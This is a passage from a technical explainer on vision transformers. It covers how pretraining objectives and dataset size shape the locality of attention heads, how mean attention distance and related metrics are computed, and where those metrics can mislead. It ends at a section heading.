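# How pretraining data and training objective affect the locality of attention heads in vision transformers

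## Vision transformers, attention heads and pretraining objectives

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that divides an image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector. It updates these vectors layer by layer, mainly through attention, which updates each vector using a weighted average of all of them. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel with separate learned parameters, and any head in any layer can use information from the whole image. But in trained models, some heads put most of their weight on patches close to the one they are updating. The number of these heads and the layers they appear in vary with the training data and task.

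*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. It adapted the transformer from language processing, where the vectors stand for pieces of text, with as few changes as possible. ViT-B/16, its base-sized model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, makes a good worked example because *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six training methods on it.

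### One image through a ViT-B/16

Cutting a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 16-pixel squares gives a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the patch token. The vector's length is the model's working width, which also happens to be 768. The model then adds one more vector, the class token (CLS), for a total of 197 tokens. The class token has no position in the image and starts out identical for every image.

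Attention by itself treats its inputs as an unordered set, so the model adds a position embedding to each token, a vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. The original ViT learns these embeddings, and at the start of training they contain no information about which patches are adjacent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches that are close together have similar position embeddings, and so do patches in the same row or column.

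The tokens now pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step with 12 heads, which gives 144 heads in all, followed by a small network that processes every token separately. Both steps add their output to each token's existing vector. The number of tokens stays the same, so a patch token in the last layer still corresponds to the same square of the image as in the first, though its vector also contains information from other parts of the image. Distances between patches are therefore still meaningful in layer 12.

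### What one head computes

A head applies three learned linear maps to every token, producing a query, a key and a value. In ViT-B each of these has $D_h = 768/12 = 64$ entries. When token $i$ gathers information, the weight it gives to token $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{197} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h}\right)}$$

and the head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ of the values. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a score for how well the query of one token fits the key of another. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_h}$ keeps the scores in a moderate range, and the rest of the formula, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The layer then joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end and passes them through a final linear map.

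For a given query, the weights $A_{ij}$ form an attention map over the image. If all scores are equal, every token gets 1/197 of the weight. A local head's maps concentrate around the query patch. The usual measure of locality is mean attention distance, the average distance between query and key patches, weighted by attention.

The formula has no term for the distance between patch $i$ and patch $j$, so locality has to come from the vectors themselves. If the query and key maps pick out the positional part of each token, patches with similar position embeddings score highly with one another. Neighbouring patches also often show the same surface, and may score highly just because they look alike.

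Convolutional networks, the older standard in computer vision, have locality built into every layer. A 3 by 3 convolution computes each output from one pixel and its eight neighbours. Even after ten such layers at full resolution, each output depends on a window only 21 pixels wide. Practical networks widen this window faster by shrinking the image along the way, but their early layers still cannot relate opposite corners of a picture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the attention layers in a ViT are global and that the model must learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch.

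"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" reports that some heads in the lowest layers of its trained models attended to most of the image, while others in the same layers had consistently small attention distances. It suggests that these local heads may serve a function similar to that of early convolutions. Training can therefore restore, in some heads, a restriction that the architecture had dropped. Whether it does so may depend on the amount of data and on the pretraining objective, the task on which the network first learns its weights before anyone adapts it to a particular use.

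### Objectives that read one vector per image

Every objective defines a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Training reduces the loss step by step. Objectives differ in what the network predicts and in which of the 197 final tokens are used to compute the loss. The next four methods compute the loss from a single vector for the whole image.

In supervised classification, the network predicts a human-assigned label, such as a breed of dog. A small classifier takes the final class token as input, and the loss compares its output with the correct label. Patch tokens affect the loss only through the attention that carries their content into the class token.

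**Image-text matching (CLIP).** CLIP is trained on images paired with captions. An image encoder and a text encoder map into a shared space, and training raises each image's similarity to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch (*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*).

In the notation of that 2023 paper, the image vector is $P\,\mathrm{ViT}(I)$, a linear projection $P$ of the final class token, so this loss also uses one vector per image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the original CLIP paper, trained its models on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

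**Contrastive learning (MoCo v3).** Contrastive methods need neither labels nor captions. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, take two random crops of each image, distort their colours and sharpness, and train the network to recognise which crops belong together. If $u$ is the vector of one crop, $w^+$ the vector of the other crop of the same image, and the $w^-$ are vectors from other images in the batch, the loss is

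$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(u \cdot w^+/\tau)}{\exp(u \cdot w^+/\tau) + \sum_{w^-} \exp(u \cdot w^-/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs. (The contrastive literature calls $u$ a query and the $w$ vectors keys. These are vectors for whole images and have nothing to do with the queries and keys inside a head.) A slowly updated copy of the network produces the $w$ vectors.

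MoCo v3 computes these vectors from the final class token, but that token is not essential. When Chen and colleagues removed it and averaged the patch tokens instead, accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-classification benchmark, fell only from 76.5% to 76.3%. The loss was still computed from one vector per image. Removing the position embeddings caused a slightly larger drop, to 74.9%, which they took as a sign that the model had not made good use of positions.

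**Self-distillation (DINO).** *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues) also compares views of one image, but without negative examples. A student network and a teacher network each turn the class token of a view into a probability distribution over a fixed number of outputs, which have no assigned meaning. The student learns to match the teacher's distribution for a different view. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher sees only large crops, while the student also sees small ones of 96 by 96 pixels, so it must often predict from a small part of the image what the teacher computed from most of it. Two adjustments to the teacher's output, centring and sharpening, stop both networks from producing the same output for every image. Walmer and colleagues classify DINO as a contrastive method. It does compare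 views, as contrastive methods do, but it has no contrastive loss, so it is safer not to call it contrastive.

### Objectives that read one prediction per patch

Masked image modelling (MIM) hides part of the image and trains the network to fill it in. The loss has a separate term for each hidden patch, so the network must make a prediction specific to each patch's location, which a single summary of the image cannot provide.

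**SimMIM** (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is the simplest version. It replaces the hidden patches with a learned placeholder, the mask token, and sends the full grid through the network. A single linear layer then predicts raw pixel values from the final token at each hidden position, and the loss is the average absolute error over the hidden pixels. By default, SimMIM hides 60% of the image in squares of 32 by 32 pixels, each covering four ViT-B/16 patches. Xie and colleagues chose large squares to force longer-range connections, because nearby pixels are so strongly correlated that a network could fill small holes by copying from the edge.

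**MAE**, the masked autoencoder, trains two networks, an encoder and a decoder. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, discard 75% of the patches at random and give the rest to the encoder, an ordinary ViT. For the example image, that leaves 49 patches. The decoder, a smaller transformer, receives the encoded patches together with mask tokens for the missing ones and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the squared error on the hidden patches only. After pretraining, the decoder is removed and the encoder receives complete images. The encoder's heads therefore learn from sparse patches, where any given neighbour is present only about a quarter of the time, but researchers later measure them on a full grid. The class token is only a placeholder during pretraining, with no loss applied to it.

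In SimMIM, the encoder's last layers must prepare the pixel predictions, while in MAE a separate decoder can take over much of that work. With a larger model, ViT-L, He and colleagues found that a linear classifier on the MAE encoder's features reached 65.5% accuracy with a one-block decoder and 73.5% with eight blocks. They attribute the gap to the last layers of an autoencoder specialising in reconstruction.

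**BEiT** (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) trains a ViT to predict a discrete code, or visual token, for each masked patch instead of its pixels. A separate pretrained network assigns each patch of the intact image one of 8,192 codes. BEiT then masks about 40% of the patches, in blocks of at least 16, and the ViT predicts each missing code from the final token at that position. As in SimMIM, mask tokens go through the whole network and there is no separate decoder.

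Bao and colleagues chose codes because, they argue, predicting pixels pushes a model towards short-range dependencies and fine detail. This is a claim about locality, but they support it with accuracy results. It has not held up well even on accuracy. He and colleagues tried BEiT's codes as the target for MAE with ViT-B and got 83.6% after fine-tuning, the same as with pixel values normalised within each patch. They also note that BEiT's implementation, unlike MAE, uses relative position information, which adds a term to the attention scores that depends on the offset between two patches. This gives BEiT a more direct route to local heads than the plain attention formula allows, whatever its target, and so complicates any comparison with MAE.

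### Datasets, and two ways to test a pretrained model

Three labelled datasets recur in the work on supervised pretraining. ImageNet-1k, often just called ImageNet, has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21k, which includes ImageNet-1k, has 14 million images in 21,000 classes. JFT-300M, Google's non-public dataset, has 303 million images in 18,000 classes, more than 200 times as many images as ImageNet-1k. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the same architectures on all three.

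MoCo v3, DINO, MAE and BEiT all pretrain on ImageNet-1k without labels, so the number of images does not explain differences among their heads. BEiT is a partial exception, since its patch codes come from a network trained on 250 million images. Comparisons with labelled training are harder to interpret because the supervised model that Walmer and colleagues use trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, and their CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. If either model differs from DINO, the cause may be the objective or the data. Augmentation, the random distortion of training images, also varies. MAE does well with cropping alone, whereas contrastive methods depend on heavier distortion.

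Researchers mostly evaluate pretrained networks with two tests. In linear probing, they freeze the network's weights and train a linear classifier on its output features. In fine-tuning, they attach a new classifier and train the whole network further on the labelled task. The two tests can rank models differently. With ViT-B, MoCo v3 beats MAE under linear probing, 76.7% to 68.0%, but MAE is slightly better after fine-tuning, 83.6% to 83.2%. He et al. describe the two measures as largely uncorrelated across their variants of MAE. They also found that retraining just the last block of a ViT-L raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, so much of what MAE had learned was evidently in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

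Anyone who claims that local or global heads are better for performance therefore has to specify the test. Fine-tuning also changes the heads' weights, so a head that was local after pretraining may not stay local. Walmer and colleagues examined BEiT before fine-tuning to isolate the effect of its pretraining, but of their six models, only the supervised one had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k labels.

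## How the distance a head attends over is measured

Mean attention distance summarizes all of a head's attention weights in one number. Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it as a counterpart to a convolutional network's receptive field, the window of pixels that can affect one output. Unlike that window, a head's reach depends on both its learned parameters and the image, so researchers have to estimate it by running the model on example images.

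### From attention weights to a distance

Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, write the calculation out in full. It starts from the weights $A_{ij}$ of one head on one image. They drop the row and column of the class token, since it has no position. The remaining weights in each row then sum to less than one, and dividing by their total makes them sum to one again:

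$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} A_{im}}$$

Here $i$, $j$ and $m$ run over the $N$ patches only, 196 of them in a ViT-B/16. If $p_i$ is the position of patch $i$ and $d_{ij} = \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert$ is the straight-line distance between two patches, the head's mean attention distance on this image is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

The inner sum is the average distance from query patch $i$ to the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. The outer sum averages over all query patches. $D$ is then averaged over images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used 128 images. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, 2021) and Walmer and colleagues both used 5,000.

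A model's head distance profile is a plot of $D$ for every head, layer by layer, with 144 points for a ViT-B. A local head has a small $D$, while a global head has a $D$ near or above the value for uniform attention, which puts equal weight on every patch. There is no agreed cutoff between the two.

Papers report $D$ on different scales, so the same score can mean different distances. Raghu and colleagues use pixels. Walmer and colleagues scale the grid to fit a square with sides of length 1. Santiago Toledo and Martínez divide by the grid's diagonal, $\sqrt{2}(G-1)$ for a grid of $G$ by $G$ patches, and *Multiscale Vision Transformers* (2021) also sets the largest possible distance to 1. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) counts in patches. On a 14 by 14 grid, a score of 0.4 is about 90 pixels if the image side is set to 1, well below the distance under uniform attention.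 If the diagonal is set to 1, the same score is about 118 pixels, slightly above that distance.

### A worked example on the 14 by 14 grid

The figures here are calculated from the formula for idealised heads, not trained ones, on an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches.

If every patch attends only to itself, $D$ is 0. If every patch attends only to a patch directly beside it, $D$ is 16 pixels. If every patch attends equally to all patches, $D$ is about 116.5 pixels, or 7.3 patch widths.

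$D$ is about 86 pixels if every query splits its weight equally among the four patches at the centre of the image, and about 161 pixels if every query attends to the same corner patch. Both are examples of homogeneous attention, in which every query has the same attention map. Uniform attention is another example.

Three heads that all ignore the query position can have mean attention distances of 86, 116.5 and 161 pixels, so the metric cannot detect homogeneous attention. It can also mislead in comparisons, because a head whose distance falls from 116.5 to 86 pixels during training may have queries that now attend more to their own neighbourhoods, or queries that now all attend to an object in the middle of the image.

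The reference value, which is the score for uniform attention, also changes with the grid. With the diagonal set to 1, it is about 0.42 on the 8 by 8 grids of Santiago Toledo and Martínez and about 0.40 on a 14 by 14 grid. With the image side set to 1, the 14 by 14 value is 0.52 if the unit square covers the whole image, or 0.56 if it extends only to the centres of the outermost patches. No head on a 14 by 14 grid can reach 1 on the diagonal scale. The maximum is about 0.78, because only the corner patches have another patch a full diagonal away.

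### Entropy, mutual information and divergence between heads

Researchers use three further measures, which all ignore the distances between patches. Attention entropy describes how widely a head spreads its weight. For query $i$ it is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde{A}_{ij} \ln \tilde{A}_{ij}$$

and the head's entropy is the average of $H_i$ over queries. Its largest possible value is $\ln N$, about 5.28 for 196 patches, and dividing by $\ln N$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising $e$ to the power $H_i$ gives an effective number of patches, so a head that shares its weight equally among four patches has $H_i = \ln 4$. Xie, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling*, use entropy in this way to separate focused heads from broad ones.

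Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much the attention map depends on the query. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, treat the query $q$ as a patch drawn at random, with probability $1/N$ for each, and the key $k$ as a patch drawn according to that query's attention weights. Then

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

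where $H(q) = \ln N$, $H(k)$ is the entropy of the attention map averaged over all queries, and $I(q,k)$ is the mutual information, the amount that knowing the query reveals about the key. It expands to

$$I(q,k) = H(k) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i$$

which makes the measure easier to read. If all queries have the same map, averaging the maps changes nothing, the two terms are equal and the NMI is zero. If each query attends to a different patch, the individual maps have little entropy while their average has a lot, and the NMI approaches 1.

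The other measure compares heads with each other. For query $i$ and two heads $g$ and $h$ in the same layer, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{j} A^{g}_{ij} \ln \frac{A^{g}_{ij}}{A^{h}_{ij}}$$

The KL divergence between two heads' attention maps for a given query is zero when the maps are the same and grows as they differ. Xie, Geng and colleagues compute it between the heads of each layer to see whether they attend to different tokens. Swapping the heads changes the result, and the divergence has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which one head gives almost no weight can dominate it. *LookHere* (2024) instead measures the diversity of heads with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded variant of KL, and with the $L_1$ and $L_2$ distances.

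NMI and KL divergence measure separate properties. The heads in a layer may each attend to a different part of the image regardless of the query, or they may all share the same attention pattern while that pattern depends strongly on the query. Park and colleagues use "attention collapse into homogeneity" for agreement across both queries and heads, so readers have to check whether a given result concerns queries or heads.

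The next table gives the calculated distance, entropy and NMI for six idealised heads on the 14 by 14 grid. In the neighbour head, each patch attends to the patch on its right, except that patches at the right edge attend to the patch on their left.

| Where every query patch puts its weight | Mean distance (pixels) | Entropy (0 to 1) | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Its right-hand neighbour | 16 | 0 | 0.99 |
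| The patch opposite it through the image centre | 171 | 0 | 1 |
| The four central patches | 86 | 0.26 | 0 |
| One corner patch | 161 | 0 | 0 |
| All patches equally | 116.5 | 1 | 0 |

(For the corner patch the NMI formula gives zero divided by zero, and 0 is the sensible convention.)

Entropy distinguishes uniform attention from attention that is only homogeneous. NMI is zero for both, and KL divergence is zero whenever the heads have identical attention maps, whatever those maps look like. But entropy cannot establish homogeneity, because three of the heads with zero entropy in the table follow the query closely. Evidence that attention is homogeneous but not uniform therefore requires both an NMI near zero and an entropy clearly below the maximum. Neither entropy nor NMI can replace distance, because a head in which each query attends to the far side of the image has the same entropy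 and NMI as one in which each query attends to itself.

"Locality" also has a second meaning in this literature. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) divides an image into areas that share a visual feature and adds up the attention a patch gives to each area. It calls attention local when patches attend to their own area, however large that area is. For example, a patch of sky that attends to the whole sky is local in this sense but could still have a large mean attention distance. The opposite is when every patch attends to the same single area, which is closer to what NMI measures.

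### Different local heads with similar distances

Two heads with small attention distances may behave quite differently. To compare such heads, Walmer and colleagues built aligned aggregated attention maps. They took the attention map of every patch in 5,000 images, shifted each map so that the query patch sat at the centre, and averaged them. The shifted average shows the shape of a local head's attention relative to the query, which a plain average over queries would blur across the image.

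They found four types of local head. Strict local heads attend almost entirely to the query's own position, and soft local heads attend to a wider neighbourhood around it. Axial local heads attend to a neighbourhood stretched along a row, a column or both. Offset local heads attend to a point or small region at a fixed displacement from the query, such as the patch above it. All the models they examined had offset heads, and some larger ones had heads with diagonal offsets.

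Three of these shapes have similar mean attention distances. Away from the image border, the distance is 16 pixels for an offset head that attends one patch upwards, 17.2 for a soft head with equal weight on a block of 3 by 3 patches, and 19.2 for an axial head with equal weight on five patches in a row. Also measuring entropy helps to distinguish them, since the offset head has zero entropy and the soft head spreads its attention over nine patches. No measure so far can distinguish an upward offset from a downward one.

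Walmer and colleagues argue that offset heads are useful because they attend in a particular direction. A convolution can check whether one feature lies above another, because each position in its window has its own weight. A soft local head can detect that a feature is nearby but not on which side. They conclude that offset heads are necessary for ViTs, but finding such heads in every model shows only that training reliably produces them, and they would have to remove the heads to show that a model needs them.

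One way to put a number on displacement is the mean attention offset, the distance from the query patch to the centre of its attention map:

$$o_i = \Big\lVert \sum_{j} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, p_j - p_i \Big\rVert$$

Away from the border, a soft head centred on its query has an offset of zero, and the head that looks one patch upwards has an offset of 16 pixels. *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) plots the offset next to mean attention distance for models whose tokens are single pixels or 2 by 2 patches. It reports that the first layer of the single-pixel model focuses far from the query even though its attention distance suggests a small region. If both measures use the same weights and scale, this can only be true relative to other layers, because a map's offset cannot exceed its mean distance, by the triangle inequality.

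Attention distance depends on where a head attends as well as how widely its attention spreads, so the still-common reading of it as the size of the attended region is not quite right. For any query, the mean squared distance equals the squared offset from the query to the centre of the attention map, plus the map's spread (variance) around that centre. A head that attends to one remote patch therefore has a large distance and no spread. The offset alone cannot distinguish uniform attention from attention to the four central patches, because both are centred on the middle of the image and have the same average offset, about 86 pixels.

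### Patch size, resolution and averaging

Distances between patches don't measure what happens inside a patch. Suppose a head averages evenly over a block of 32 by 32 pixels. In a model with 32-pixel patches, the block is one patch attending to itself, so the distance is 0. In a model with 16-pixel patches, the block covers four patches, and the distance is about 14 pixels. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with trained models support this. In the early layers, their single-pixel model attended more to small groups of pixels than the model with 2 by 2 patches did.

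Walmer and colleagues compared 20 models, with grids from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28 patches, by measuring distance as a fraction of the image's side. This removes only part of the effect of grid size. Uniform attention has an average distance of about 0.52 on all of the grids, but a head that attends to the next patch has a distance of 0.14 on the coarsest grid and 0.036 on the finest. Whether those two heads are equally local depends on whether distance is measured in patches or as a fraction of the image's side.

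Resolution has a similar effect. Researchers often fine-tune ViTs on larger images with the same patch size, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues mostly used 384 pixels a side. At that size, the grid grows to 24 by 24 patches and the distance for uniform attention rises from 116.5 to about 200 pixels. Distances measured before and after such fine-tuning are therefore comparable only if they use the same input size or a relative scale. *LookHere* shows how attention maps vary with resolution, displaying ten heads at seven image sizes for each of ten position encoding methods, with the query always at the centre.

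Averaging can hide how attention is distributed, both across a layer's heads and within a single head. If eleven heads in a layer attend uniformly and the twelfth attends only to the query patch, the layer's average distance is 107 pixels, which doesn't reveal the local head. Plotting each head separately avoids this problem, but each head's distance is also an average. A head that puts 86% of each query's weight on the query patch and spreads the other 14% over the whole image scores 16 pixels, the same as a head that attends only to an adjacent patch.

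Distance is linear in the renormalised attention weights, so averaging the weights over images before computing it gives the same result as averaging the per-image distances. Entropy and NMI are not linear, so the order of averaging can change their values. For example, a head that picks a different single patch in each image has zero entropy on every image, yet its average map may be almost uniform. This matters in practice because the explicitly supervised models of Walmer and colleagues attend strongly to a few scattered patches whose positions change from image to image. Santiago Toledo and Martínez avoid the problem by computing both distance and entropy image by image.

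A head can have a large attention distance without having learned to attend to distant patches. In an untrained head, small random weights make the query-key scores nearly equal, so attention is nearly uniform. *Multiscale Vision Transformers* plotted the distances of an untrained ViT and found roughly the same mean in every layer. If a trained head's distance is near the uniform value, the head may have learned to attend across the whole image, or training may have changed it little. Plotting the distances at initialisation next to those after training would help to distinguish these cases, but few papers do this.

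Mean attention distance also covers only what a head adds to a token's existing vector, which already carries information about the token's own patch. Raghu and colleagues measured how strongly a central token responds to each input pixel, using gradients averaged over 32 images. The token depended strongly on its own patch when they measured after the heads' output was added to the existing vector, and much less when they measured before. A layer whose heads all attend globally can therefore still pass on mostly local information.

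Still, mean attention distance does track a real difference in what heads compute. Raghu and colleagues grouped heads from the first layer of a ViT, from most local to most global, and compared each group's outputs with the early layers of a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of features arrange the same images. Similarity to the ResNet fell steadily as the groups' mean distance rose.

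### Weight on tokens that carry little information

Because attention weights always sum to one, a head with nothing useful to gather must still put its weight somewhere. Many models send it to a few tokens that attract attention from most queries, known as attention sinks. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, measure the strength of a possible sink $s$ as the average weight it receives from a set $\mathcal{I}$ of queries:

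$$\mathrm{sink}(s;\mathcal{I}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} A_{is}$$

In the three large models examined, two trained with DINOv2 (a successor to DINO) and one with the CLIP objective, the class token was the main sink in early layers and patch tokens were the main sinks in deeper layers.

Both cases distort attention distance. When the class token is the sink, the calculation discards most of the weight and scales up the rest. If a head gives 95% of its weight to the class token, for example, its distance is computed from only the other 5%. When a patch is the sink, the calculation includes it, and the distance depends mostly on where that patch is in the image. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that these patches are mainly in the background near the image boundary, far from most queries. A nearly inactive head can therefore look strongly global.

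*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces patch sinks to fewer than ten neurons that respond strongly at certain patches that resemble their surroundings, such as plain background. The vectors of those patches become unusually large, and attention concentrates on them in the following layers. In the model it examined, this began at layer 6. If other models behave the same way, sinks are most likely to distort attention distances in the middle and late layers, which most of the claims about pretraining objectives concern.

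One proposed remedy is to add registers, extra learned tokens with no position in the image, to absorb this attention. According to Fesser and colleagues, registers relocate the sinks instead of removing them, which makes it hard to compare distances between models with and without registers. Suppose a head puts 80% of each query's weight on a corner patch and 20% on the query patch itself. Its distance is about 129 pixels, above the value for uniform attention. If a register now takes the 80%, and the researcher drops registers along with the class token and renormalises, the distance falls to 0, even though the head treats ordinary patches the same way as before.

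Researchers disagree about whether sink tokens carry useful information. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) summarises the earlier finding that sink tokens lose their local detail and hold information about the whole image, so a classifier does well using just one of them. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that sink tokens in a CLIP model decode into words for the main object, such as "cat" or "person". But *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) finds that CLIP's sink tokens are very similar across images and takes them to be mostly redundant. These findings may be compatible, because tokens that are very similar across images could still have a smaller part that varies with the image.

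Fesser and colleagues offer a more direct test, based on the values that a head reads from its sinks. In the largest DINOv2 model, they found some sinks, mostly in early and middle layers, whose values were less than a fifth of the normal size and contributed almost nothing. Other sinks, mostly in deeper layers, had values of normal size and added nearly the same vector to every token. Both kinds produce similar attention weights, and the distance to the sink doesn't measure how far information has travelled for either kind. A sink with a value close to zero passes on almost no information, and if a sink holds a summary of the whole image, its position doesn't indicate where that information came from.

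Sinks also affect NMI. NMI is close to zero when every query puts most of its weight on one background patch, just as it is when every query attends to the main object. Entropy may also be low in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the attention maps or the size of the values.

Some recent work makes these problems easier to spot. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* reports the weight on prefix tokens (the class token and any registers) separately from distance and entropy. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) classifies a patch as a sink if the class token attends to that patch at least as much as the class token attends to itself, and found only two or three of the strongest sinks per image. A researcher could drop the sink patches and renormalise again to see how much a head's distance depends on them. However, the rule uses attention averaged over all heads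 in a layer, and Fesser and colleagues found that sinks are specific to particular heads. In one DINOv2 model, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never had one. A head distance profile should therefore include each head's sink strength.

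## Supervised training: dataset size, model size and augmentation

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced mean attention distance and applied it to models trained to classify labelled images. They found both local and global heads in the lowest layers. Distances grew with depth for all heads, and most heads in the second half of the network attended widely.

They also built hybrid models, in which the transformer receives the output of a ResNet instead of raw image patches. Strongly local heads were less pronounced in these hybrids. The ResNet's convolutions had already combined neighbouring pixels, so heads that do the same job would be less useful. Based on this result, they suggested that local heads work like early convolutions.

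Raghu and colleagues then examined whether local heads depend on the amount of training data. Their evidence supports a weaker claim than the one later papers often take from it, that a ViT needs a huge dataset to learn local attention. Dataset size was not the only thing that changed in their comparison, and one of their own models is an exception to that claim.

### JFT-300M against ImageNet alone

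Raghu and colleagues used two large models in their main comparison. ViT-L/16 has 24 layers and 307 million parameters, and ViT-H/14 has 32 layers and 632 million parameters. They ranked the heads within each layer by mean attention distance and plotted the two lowest and two highest layers. The test images came from ImageNet regardless of the training dataset.

After training on JFT-300M, both larger models had local and global heads in their two lowest layers and only global heads in their two highest. After training on ImageNet alone, their lowest layers had not learned to attend locally, apparently because about 1.3 million images were too few for these two models. ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, had local heads in its low layers after training on either dataset.

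When Raghu and colleagues compared a vision transformer with a ResNet, the most local first-layer heads had the most convolution-like outputs. They call this an interventional test, but they only selected groups of heads from a trained model. Testing whether the model needs those features would require removing the heads or preventing them from forming.

In a comparison of whole networks, the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's. A ViT seems to complete early processing in fewer layers, perhaps because its global heads can already combine distant parts of the image.

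### Do local heads go with higher accuracy?

Raghu and colleagues suggest, based on a correlation, that local information in early layers is important for strong performance. Without JFT-300M, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 lack local heads and perform much worse. ViT-B/32 keeps its local heads and, they write, performs similarly with or without the dataset.

The accuracies Dosovitskiy and colleagues published for these architectures only partly fit this argument. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning alongside Raghu and colleagues' findings for the lowest layers.

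| Model | Trained on ImageNet only | Pretrained on JFT-300M | Local heads with ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 73.4% | 80.7% | Yes |
| ViT-L/16 | 76.5% | 87.1% | No |
| ViT-H/14 | Not reported | 88.0% | No |

ViT-B/32 gains about 7 points from JFT-300M. That is less than the gain of almost 11 points for ViT-L/16, but it is hardly similar performance. (On CIFAR-10, an easier benchmark of small images in ten classes, the gap for ViT-B/32 is under one point, so the description does hold for some tasks.)

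With ImageNet alone, the model without local heads was about 3 points more accurate than the model with them. Patch size probably explains much of this gap, since smaller patches preserve more detail, and ViT-L/32 reached only 71.2%. Even so, the comparison doesn't support the idea that local heads raise accuracy.

Comparing datasets for a single model has a different weakness, because the resulting models differ in much more than head locality. Raghu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of each layer and found an accuracy gap of about 30 percentage points, even in the middle layers, between large models pretrained on JFT-300M and the same models trained only on ImageNet. The ImageNet-only models are worse in many ways, and their lack of local heads could be a cause of this, a symptom of it, or neither.

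### What changed along with the number of images

JFT-300M has far more classes and images than ImageNet-1k, and the training recipe probably differed too. Raghu and colleagues do not state the recipe for their ImageNet-only models, but they cite the earlier ViT paper for the models' performance. In that paper, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a separate recipe for each dataset. Their settings for ViT-L/16 are below. The totals for images and updates are calculated from the number of epochs and the batch size of 4,096.

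| Setting | JFT-300M | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the dataset (epochs) | 7 or 14 | 300 |
| Images processed, counting repeats | 2.1 or 4.2 billion | 0.39 billion |
| Weight updates | 520,000 or 1,040,000 | 95,000 |
| Base learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.003 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dropout | None | 0.1 |

Santiago Toledo and Martínez write that Raghu and colleagues kept the training protocol fixed and varied only the dataset size. This description is wrong if the models followed these recipes.

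Some of these differences could affect attention distance. A head starts out close to uniform attention, and the JFT-300M recipe has five to eleven times as many updates to change that, though the higher learning rate on ImageNet may partly make up for having fewer updates. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, was also three times as strong on ImageNet, and smaller query and key weights make attention more uniform. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation on these models.

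However, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the same ImageNet recipe for ViTs of every size. If Raghu and colleagues did too, ViT-B/32 developed local heads under the same settings in which ViT-L/16 did not, so something about the model must matter as well as the recipe.

Model size is the obvious candidate explanation, and the one later authors usually mention. But ViT-B/32 also has larger patches than the other two models. It divides a 224-pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid, a quarter as many patches as ViT-L/16's 14 by 14 grid. Attention distances for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32 trained on ImageNet alone would separate the effect of model size from that of patch size, but Raghu and colleagues don't report them for either model.

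Raghu and colleagues plotted only four of each model's 24 or 32 layers, too few to establish that a model has no local heads anywhere. Walmer and colleagues found more global heads in the initial layers of all their models, followed by shorter attention distances around layers 3 to 6, which Raghu and colleagues did not plot. ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet may therefore have local heads just after its initial layers.

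### ViT-B pretrained on datasets of different sizes

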